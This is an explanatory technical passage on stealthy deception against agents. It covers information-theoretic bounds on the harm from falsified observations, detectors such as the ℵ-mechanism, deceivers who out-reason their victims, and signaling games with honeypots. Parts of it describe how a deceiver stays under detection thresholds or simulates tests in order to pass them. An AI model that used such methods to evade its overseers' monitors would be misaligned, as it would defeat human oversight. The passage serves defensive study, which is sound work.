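If the agent records its rewards, a stealthy deceiver can't do much harm in any episode. Let $R(h)$ be the return of a history $h$ that includes the rewards, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. Falsification changes the distribution of histories from $P$ to $Q$. In effect, it moves an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance from some histories to others, and each unit of probability that moves lowers the average return by at most $\Delta$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit in terms of the KL divergence:

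$$\mathbb{E}_P[R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \;\le\; \Delta\, TV(Q,P) \;\le\; \Delta\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\|P)}$$

When the divergence is zero, the loss is zero, so a perfect illusory attack cannot harm an agent that sees its rewards.

The Tiger agent that listens once, this time with an even prior and visible rewards, earns either 9 or −21 points, so $\Delta$ is 30. By the bound, a deceiver who leaves 0.1 nats of evidence per game can lower the agent's return by at most $30\sqrt{0.05}$, or 6.7 points. The best deceiver at that level lowers it by 5.4 points, by flipping about a quarter of the readings, so the bound is fairly tight.

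At 0.1 nats per game, the agent would still have evidence of 20 to 1 after about 30 games. A deceiver who wants to stay hidden indefinitely has to limit the total instead. The square root in the bound favours small doses, so the deceiver does best to spread the total evenly. If $\kappa$ is the total divergence allowed over $n$ games, each game gets $\kappa/n$, and the sum of the losses obeys

$$\text{total loss} \;\le\; n\,\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2n}} \;=\; \Delta\sqrt{\frac{n\kappa}{2}}$$

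The total loss therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of games. The table shows the result for a total of 0.1 nats. At that total, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 0.69.

| Games | Greatest loss per game | Greatest total loss | Bound on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 480 | 671 |

If the agent never reacted, a deceiver who inverted every reading would lower its score by 210,000 points over 10,000 games. Having to avoid detection by a good test reduces this loss by more than 99%.

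The limit on the total loss holds for $D(Q\|P)$, but Franzmeyer and colleagues define their attacks by $D(P\|Q)$, which gives no such limit. For example, a deceiver could toss a coin once, before the first game, and then either invert every reading or never interfere. Every history is at least half as likely under this scheme as under the honest model, so $D(P\|Q)$ never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the agent plays. Yet the expected loss grows by 10.5 points with every game. $D(Q\|P)$ also keeps growing, which reflects that the agent will eventually be almost certain of the inversion if it happens. A defender who wants to limit repeated losses should therefore use $D(Q\|P)$.

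#### A deceiver who can afford to be caught

Some deceivers only need to postpone detection. Suppose the one-listen agent runs a CUSUM test designed for the deceiver's flipping rate, with a threshold of 6.9 nats, and the deception ends when the alarm sounds.

| Share of readings flipped | Evidence per game (nats) | Games until the alarm | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.21 | 6 | 120 |
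| 26% | 0.1 | 69 | 370 |
| 8% | 0.01 | 690 | 1,090 |

A more cautious deceiver does less harm per game but more in total before the alarm. Halving the loss per game roughly quarters the evidence per game, so detection takes about four times as long and the total loss roughly doubles. This is a good reason not to judge a detector only by how quickly it catches blatant falsification. A detector's value also depends on how long the agent will be in use, because a deceiver who flips 8% of the readings needs about 76 games to do as much harm as one who flips all of them does before the alarm.

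#### Using the bound to find a trace

The bound also implies that a large loss of reward must be detectable in any record that includes the rewards. CartPole gives one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, up to 500, so an episode's return equals its length. The perfect attack lowers the average return from 500 to 30, a loss of 470 out of a range of 500. The total variation distance must therefore be at least 0.94 if the record shows when the episode ended, so some test must have error rates that sum to at most 0.06.

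An agent can easily test for the attack on CartPole by checking when episodes end. An episode without falsified observations lasts 500 steps, so the agent can raise the alarm whenever one ends much earlier, especially if the pole looked upright at the time. The attack is undetectable only if the agent ignores when episodes end.

The important condition is therefore that the history determines the return, which it can do without a separate reward signal. Franzmeyer and colleagues also gave a CartPole agent one channel that the deceiver could not alter, which they call "reality feedback", and trained the agent against an adversary. The agent gained more from a true view of the pole than from a true view of the cart. The bound may explain this difference if episodes usually end because the pole falls, since a true view of the pole then comes close to showing the agent its reward.

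### When the record does not reveal the loss

If the history contains neither the rewards nor anything that determines them, the bound no longer applies. With an even prior, the inverting kernel keeps the divergence at zero, so the readings contain no evidence of falsification, but the lead-of-two agent still loses 28.2 points in every game.

Research on control systems covers both situations. The nearly undetectable attack by Khazraei and colleagues on unstable machines doesn't contradict the bound, because the harm is to the machine's true position, and the controller has only falsified readings of that position.

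Bai and colleagues study a deceiver who replaces the controller's commands and leaves its readings alone, so the readings can show the effects. They limit how quickly the best detector's false-alarm rate can fall as the record grows, which amounts to a limit on the divergence per step. A simple case gives an idea of the damage this permits (derived). Suppose the controller's prediction errors normally have a variance of 1, and the deceiver raises it to $v$. For normally distributed errors, the divergence per step is

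$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v - 1 - \ln v)$$

A limit of 0.1 nats per step allows $v$ to reach 1.77. Reducing the limit a hundredfold, to 0.001 nats, lowers the maximum $v$ to 1.065, so the additional squared error falls by a factor of about 12. The earlier inequality doesn't cover this case, because squared errors have no maximum, but the additional error still grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

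Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, also study false commands, but in a Markov decision process. They too measure stealth with information theory. Weighing this measure directly against the damage gives a problem that is hard to solve, so they use an upper bound on detectability instead. The best attack is then a random rule that stays the same over time. In tests on an inventory problem and a linear control system, it lowered performance while remaining hard to detect. Because the bound overestimates the deceiver's risk, a better attack could do more harm at the same level of detectability.

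Russo and Proutiere leave falsified observations to later work. Their results may not apply there, because false observations can hide both the state and the reward from the agent. When a deceiver instead replaces the agent's commands, the agent can still see which state it reaches. If its reward depends only on the states it visits, its history determines its return, and the bound above applies.

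Yang and colleagues' experiments on language-model agents suggest that even an agent's informal sense of what is plausible restricts a deceiver. The agents adopted plausible false search results far more often than absurd ones. When the false result is a number, keeping it plausible limits the size of the error and so, in many tasks, the harm. When it is a name or a date, plausibility may not limit the harm, because a believable wrong answer can do as much damage as an absurd one. An agent that never learns whether its answer was right is also in the same position as a Tiger agent that never sees what is behind the door.

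### Computing the best attack and the best defence

McMahan and colleagues list the changes that the deceiver may make in each situation, such as replacing an image only with a similar one, and assume that any change on the list will go unnoticed. This definition of stealth uses no probabilities. The deceiver can alter the agent's observations, actions and rewards, as well as the state of the world.

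For a fixed agent, finding the most harmful sequence of changes is then an ordinary planning problem for the deceiver. Its state consists of the true state and whatever has already happened in the current step. The problem is only polynomially larger than the agent's own, so standard methods can solve it efficiently. Rahmani and colleagues prove that choosing which readings to change is NP-hard when the deceiver has to fix one rule in advance and stay within a budget. That result doesn't apply here because the deceiver sees the true state and makes a new choice at every step.

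A list of permitted changes describes stealth poorly, however, because it cannot limit the evidence in the whole record. A deceiver that may flip one Tiger reading may flip all of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues handle such a limit by including the agent's entire history in the deceiver's state. This makes the deceiver's problem far larger, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length. A detector that keeps a record thus makes a stealthy attack harder to compute as well as less harmful.

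The defender's problem is harder still. McMahan and colleagues treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the deceiver responds with the best attack against it from a list. The agent wants the policy that does best under this response. Such a policy guarantees a minimum return against every attack on the list, whereas an agent that prepares for only one known attack remains vulnerable to others.

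When the deceiver can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, because the agent faces a POMDP even if the deceiver's rule never changes. When the agent sees the true state and the deceiver can alter only states, actions and rewards, the best defence for a task with a fixed number of steps can be computed in polynomial time. False observations therefore make the defence hard to compute in general, but they aren't always the most harmful attack. In the grid world, the best attack on the agent's actions lowered its return to −160, compared with −100 for false observations.

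For nonlinear systems, *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses simulation to approximate the strategies of the deceiver and the controller. The deceiver is penalized for the KL divergence it creates, and the controller chooses its policy assuming it faces such a deceiver. The policy is useful only if the penalty reflects how much the deceiver minds being detected, which a defender usually has to guess.

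Even the best policy guarantees little if the list of permitted changes is long enough, so McMahan and colleagues conclude that the agent also needs better detection to shorten the list. In the grid world, the agent kept its full return because the guards left a safe route open and the agent knew where they were watching. With the same guards, the agent that didn't use this knowledge walked into the lava.

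## Detecting and deterring a deceiver the agent cannot model

In a game between two agents, each observes the other's actions, so one can deceive the other without altering any readings, by acting as a different kind of opponent would. If the deceiver reasons one level deeper than its victim, the victim's list of possible opponents doesn't include the deceiver. The victim then can't work out what the deceiver is doing, but it may notice that something is wrong and may be able to make the deception unprofitable.

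### Interactive POMDPs and depth of mentalising

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes such games as interactive POMDPs. The hidden state contains the state of the world and a model of the other agent, including its beliefs, preferences and sensors. This is similar to the enlarged POMDP that adds the kernel to the hidden state, except that the hidden state now includes the other agent's beliefs, which change during the game.

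Their two-agent Tiger game shows the benefit of modeling the other agent. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. Each agent hears the tiger, and also hears creaks that indicate with 90% accuracy whether the other agent has opened a door. An ordinary POMDP can include the other agent only as noise, such as a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens. With an interactive POMDP, an agent can estimate what the other has heard so far, and therefore when it is likely to open a door.

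An agent's beliefs about its opponent may include beliefs about what the opponent believes about the agent, and so on. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of these levels an agent can handle its depth of mentalising, and counts from −1. An agent at depth −1 reacts without any model of its opponent. An agent at depth 0 assumes that its opponent is at depth −1 and tries to infer the opponent's type. An agent at depth 1 assumes that its opponent is at depth 0, so it can simulate how each of its own actions will change the opponent's beliefs.

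Extra depth takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers $M$ models at each of $l$ levels has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by tracking a sample of beliefs at every level, but this doesn't reduce the number of policies the agent has to consider.

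More computing power wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that reasons to any finite depth can meet an opponent that reasons more deeply. To predict every opponent, the agent would have to model opponents that model the agent completely, including its model of them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

### How a closed list produces a false belief

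Alon and colleagues test their ideas on a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver has depth 0, and its list contains three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two have thresholds $\psi$ of 0.1 and 0.5, and value an accepted offer $a$ at $1 - a - \psi$. They start with offers close to zero and raise them when the receiver refuses. The receiver therefore does best by refusing a threshold sender's low offers and accepting any offer from a random sender, whose offers it cannot influence.

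After each offer, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the three sender types on its list, which always add up to 1. Any fourth type has a prior of zero, as a missing kernel does, so if the sender is of a fourth type and the receiver becomes certain of a type, it will be the wrong one.

The deceiver is a sender of depth 1 that wants the receiver to accept low offers, so it poses as a random sender. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers much less. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so it is exactly as likely to make 12 offers of 0.1 as any other sequence of 12 offers.

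That alone doesn't protect the disguise, because Bayes' rule compares how likely each type is to make the offers, and a threshold sender would also make low ones. But under the rules, the deceiver can make the false belief permanent (derived). If the receiver has accepted every offer so far, a threshold sender never raises its offer. A single increase at that point therefore rules out both threshold types, and the receiver will then believe the sender is random whatever it offers next.

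The test of total surprise can't expose the deceiver either. Every offer has a predictive probability of 1/11 under the random type, so each one is exactly as surprising as expected (derived).

In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type the most likely in every round. It continued to accept, although a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more.

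### Testing each type on the list

Bayes' rule finds the type on the list that fits best, even if none fits well. Alon and colleagues add a detector, the ℵ-mechanism (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), that tests each type separately and doesn't need a model of the deceiver.

The simplest version uses typicality, an idea from information theory. A history is typical of a type if each action occurs about as often as that type would produce it. Let $F_h(a)$ be the share of action $a$ in the history and $F_\theta(a)$ its probability under type $\theta$. The history passes if, for every action,

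$$|F_h(a) - F_\theta(a)| \le \delta\,F_\theta(a)$$

Applying this to first readings in the Tiger problem catches the deceiver who makes every game begin with "left", whom the test of total surprise misses.

Counting works badly in short games. In 12 rounds, a random sender makes each offer 1.09 times on average. If $\delta$ is below 0.83, no 12-round history can pass, because at least one offer must occur more than once. With $\delta$ between 0.83 and 1, a random sender passes about once in 1,200 games (derived). Alon and colleagues therefore let $\delta$ change with the length of the history. Counting also ignores order, so it suits only senders whose offers don't depend on earlier rounds, which excludes the threshold types.

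For the ultimatum game, the receiver uses compression instead of counting. It simulates 200 histories for each type and compresses them and the real history with gzip, a common file-compression program. The type passes if the real history's compression ratio lies between the $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ percentiles of the simulated ones. A sender that keeps repeating the same offer produces a history that compresses too well. But histories contain at most 12 offers, and many different histories that short probably compress equally well.

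In the second test, the receiver simulates its total reward against each type 200 times and checks whether its real total lies between the $\omega$ and $1-\omega$ percentiles. If the receiver accepts every offer from a random sender, it should collect 6 units on average over 12 rounds, and the 10th percentile is about 4.6 (derived). To pass this test to the end with $\omega = 0.1$, a deceiver must therefore give the receiver at least 4.6 units, rather than the 1.2 it would give by offering 0.1 in every round.

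For each type, the detector combines the two results with its own earlier verdict:

$$f_t(\theta) = f_{t-1}(\theta) \wedge Z_1(\theta) \wedge Z_2(\theta)$$

Here $Z_1$ is the typicality or compression test, $Z_2$ is the reward test, and $\wedge$ means "and". A type that fails once stays off the list permanently, because Alon and colleagues assume that opponents don't change type. The detector raises the alarm when no types are left on the list.

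### Refusal as a threat

After the alarm, the receiver switches to a policy that ignores its belief, because every type the belief covers has failed. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver plays minimax, choosing the action with the best worst case. In a mixed-motive game, where both sides can gain, it refuses every offer until the game ends. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a grim trigger.

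Suppose the deceiver is offering 0.1 units per round and six rounds remain. By refusing in all six, the receiver gives up 0.6 units and denies the deceiver 5.4 (derived). A receiver that cared only about its own remaining reward would keep accepting, so it has to commit to refusing before the game starts.

The refusal saves reward only if the threat of it changes the deceiver's behaviour before the alarm. The deceiver therefore has to know about the threat. In these simulations it does, because it can simulate the receiver completely, including the detector. A deceiver that didn't know would make the same low offers until the alarm, and then both sides would get nothing. The refusal must also hurt the deceiver. It wouldn't deter someone who falsifies a Tiger agent's readings only to lower its reward, because the agent would give up reward by refusing.

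### Results in the ultimatum game

With the detector in place, the deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it varied its offers more and gave the receiver enough to keep its total reward within the limits for a while. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. With $\delta$ raised to 0.3, the deceiver with the low threshold triggered the detector after six rounds, and the ratio was still lower than without the detector.

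A smaller ratio doesn't mean the receiver earned more, because both totals can fall. Alon and colleagues also measured the receiver's average reward per round for five values of $\delta$ and five of $\omega$. The text reports 50 runs for each of the 25 combinations, but the caption to the reward results reports 20.

| Sender | Benchmark for the receiver | Receiver's reward with the detector |
|---|---|---|
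| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at loose settings, close to nothing at strict ones |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 for most settings, about 0.2 at best |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 for only one of the 25 settings |

Alon and colleagues call the benchmark of 0.1 the "sucker payoff". They also report that some settings cut the receiver's reward from the low-threshold deceiver by more than half compared with the game without a detector.

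It isn't clear which settings gave the best result. The paper describes them as a loose typicality test and a strict reward test with a small $\omega$. But in the published algorithm, a small $\omega$ makes the reward test loose.

The two deceivers respond differently because they gain different amounts from imitating a random sender, which gives away half the money on average. By its own valuation, a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 still gains 0.4 per round this way, while one with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing (derived). The high-threshold deceiver therefore has no reason to keep up the disguise under a strict reward test. In the simulations, it quickly set off the alarm, and both players lost most of their reward.

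Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence because the deceiver gains little. But it saves the receiver no reward in 24 of the 25 settings, where accepting 0.1 in every round would have earned at least as much. It could still benefit the receiver in the long run if other deceivers heard about it and stayed away, but the simulations don't test this.

The reward test usually raised the alarm first, but the compression test was more likely to do so when the reward test's limits were wide. Against the low-threshold deceiver, the compression test tended to raise the alarm in the early rounds, perhaps because that deceiver pays enough to pass the reward test but repeats its offers.

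#### False alarms and room to deceive

The detector often mistook a random sender for a deceiver, even though a random sender is on the receiver's list and isn't trying to do harm. The probability of a false alarm stayed below 50% at the loosest settings and rose to almost 100% at strict ones. With $\omega = 0.3$ and exact percentiles, only offers from 0.3 to 0.7 pass the reward test in the first round, so a random sender fails it 55% of the time (derived). These errors accumulate over the game because a type that fails never returns to the list.

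Half of them are unnecessary in that first round. The reward test also fails a sender that gives too much, though Alon and colleagues note that a defender could remove the upper limit. They suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a measure of how well each type fits, which would let the receiver respond less drastically to weak evidence.

Looser settings reduce false alarms but give the deceiver more room to deceive. It can simulate the tests and make the lowest offers that still pass. Alon and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises against it. Having to pass the tests still limits the deceiver, much as the need for stealth limits an illusory attack. If the deceiver imitated a random sender perfectly, the receiver would earn 0.5 per round, the same as with a real random sender.

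The detector's value depends on which senders the receiver expects to meet. Even at loose settings, it lowers reward by about 0.1 per round against a random sender, and it raises reward by at most about 0.1 per round against the low-threshold deceiver. If one setting could achieve both figures, and these were the only two kinds of sender, the detector would raise average reward only if more than half of the senders were deceivers (derived).

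As in the Tiger problem, an error in the agent's model may set off the alarm when there is no deceiver, and permanent refusal is a harsh response to such an error.

### The zero-sum game

Alon and colleagues' second game gives better results. Nature chooses one of two payoff tables at random and keeps it for 12 rounds:

$$G_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

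In each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The chosen entry is the row player's gain and the column player's loss. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. They see each other's choices but learn their rewards only at the end.

An informed row player of depth −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. In $G_1$ it picks the top row, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 2/3 for the bottom row. In $G_2$ it picks the bottom row. A column player of depth 0 infers the table from the row chosen, then picks the column where it loses nothing, which is the middle one in $G_1$ and the left one in $G_2$.

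A row player of depth 1 exploits this. If the table is $G_1$, the row player starts with the bottom row, so the column player concludes that the table is $G_2$ and picks the left column, which would be safe in $G_2$ but loses the column player 4 points in $G_1$. On average, the row player scored 7 points more than the column player.

A column player of depth 2 recognizes the bluff, picks the right column while the row player plays the bottom row of $G_1$, and gains 2 per round. The row player can't model an opponent that deep, so it attributes these choices to chance and keeps losing.

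Alon and colleagues then gave this row player the detector. Only the typicality test could work, because the rewards were hidden. Once the column player's choices became too unusual for a depth-0 player, the row player switched to minimax. In $G_1$ the worst outcome is 0 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, so the row player chose the top row, which is also the honest choice. The column player responded with the middle column, and both scored zero.

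Minimax did well here because the row player knew the table and could choose the top row, which never lost. The column player has no such option. If it doesn't trust the row player's choices, its safest choice is the right-hand column, where it can still lose 2 per round (derived). The top row also protected the row player whether or not its opponent knew about the detector, so the outcome didn't depend on a threat.

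### When both sides know the detector's accuracy

The ℵ-mechanism's error rates depend on how the deceiver behaves, so its overall value is hard to calculate. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study a simpler case in which the error rates are fixed and both sides know them. A sender knows which of two types it is and sends a message claiming to be one of them. A detector raises an alarm with probability $d$ if the message is false and $f$ if it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, then tries to guess the sender's type, while the sender tries to make it guess wrong.

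In their main example, the deceiver is defending a computer network, which reverses the usual roles. Some of the network's machines are real production systems, and others are honeypots, decoys that record what an attacker does. The defender can make a honeypot look busy or a production system look idle. The attacker may notice signs of this deception, such as mouse movements that follow an artificial pattern, before deciding whether to attack.

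Pawlick and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If one type is much more common, the receiver ignores both the message and the alarm and guesses the common type. Otherwise, both sides choose partly at random. From their formulas, the probability that the receiver guesses correctly in this second case is (derived)

$$g = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d-f}{1+|d+f-1|}\right)$$

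whichever type the sender is. The receiver's accuracy rises with $d - f$, the detector's quality. For a given quality, it is highest when $d + f = 1$, so that the detector misses lies as often as it raises false alarms. For example, $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ give 75%, while $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ give 80%.

Pawlick and colleagues found both effects in numerical experiments and left the proofs for later. Both effects follow from the formula, because the receiver uses the detector only when using it loses less than ignoring it. A better detector therefore never harms the receiver, but it helps only if it is accurate enough to change the receiver's guess.

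#### Honesty and accuracy

A detector with a high detection rate and many false alarms makes the sender more truthful than one with a low detection rate and few false alarms. Suppose a mistake about either type is equally bad for the receiver, and neither type is much more common. The sender then tells the truth 75% of the time with $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, but 25% of the time with $d = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$. The receiver guesses correctly 75% of the time with either detector (derived), because it knows how often the sender lies and allows for it, just as an agent that knows about the inverting kernel can reverse its readings.

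#### Can better detection help the deceiver?

Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games*, report that evidence of deception always benefits the deceived player and sometimes benefits the deceiver too, as in the honeypot example.

Suppose 10 of 100 machines are honeypots. In the paper's example, the attacker gains 15 points by attacking a production system rather than leaving it alone, and 22 by avoiding a honeypot rather than attacking it. If a detector is right 80% of the time about both true and false messages, an attacker that relies on it loses an average of 3.1 points per machine through mistakes. Attacking everything loses only 2.2, so the attacker ignores the detector. If the detector is right 90% of the time, relying on it loses 1.6 points per machine, so the attacker starts to use it. The attacker then avoids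 nine of the ten honeypots but also mistakenly leaves nine of the 90 production systems alone (derived).

The defender has lost nine chances to study the attacker and saved nine production systems. If the defender values saving a production system more than luring the attacker into a honeypot, the better detector has helped both sides. Pawlick and colleagues simulated three detectors and found that the defender did best with the most accurate one when 10% of machines were honeypots, but with the least accurate one when 40% were.

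This is possible only because the two sides value the outcomes differently. In a zero-sum game, anything the receiver gains comes from the sender. A deceiver that aims only to lower a Tiger agent's reward therefore can't benefit from a better detector.

#### Why the accuracy has to be fixed

When the receiver relies on the detector, its equilibrium strategy earns the same expected reward whatever the sender does. The receiver therefore doesn't need to model the sender's reasoning, however deep that reasoning is.

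A second microphone has this effect in the Tiger problem. Suppose a deceiver who knows where the tiger is controls the first microphone, and the agent takes one reading from each. The agent treats a disagreement as an alarm, so $d$ is 0.85 and $f$ is 0.15. By the formula, it picks the right door 85% of the time, the same as if it listened only to the second microphone (derived). The deceiver can't reduce the agent's accuracy below 85%, but the agent can't rely on the first microphone for any improvement.

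The guarantee holds only if the deceiver can't influence the detector. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) explicitly assumes that neither player controls the probability of an alarm. This assumption is reasonable for a second microphone that the deceiver can't reach, but it fails in the ultimatum game, where the evidence is the deceiver's own offers and the deceiver can choose offers that pass the tests. A detection rate measured against deceivers who don't know about the tests will therefore overestimate how often a deceiver who does know is detected.
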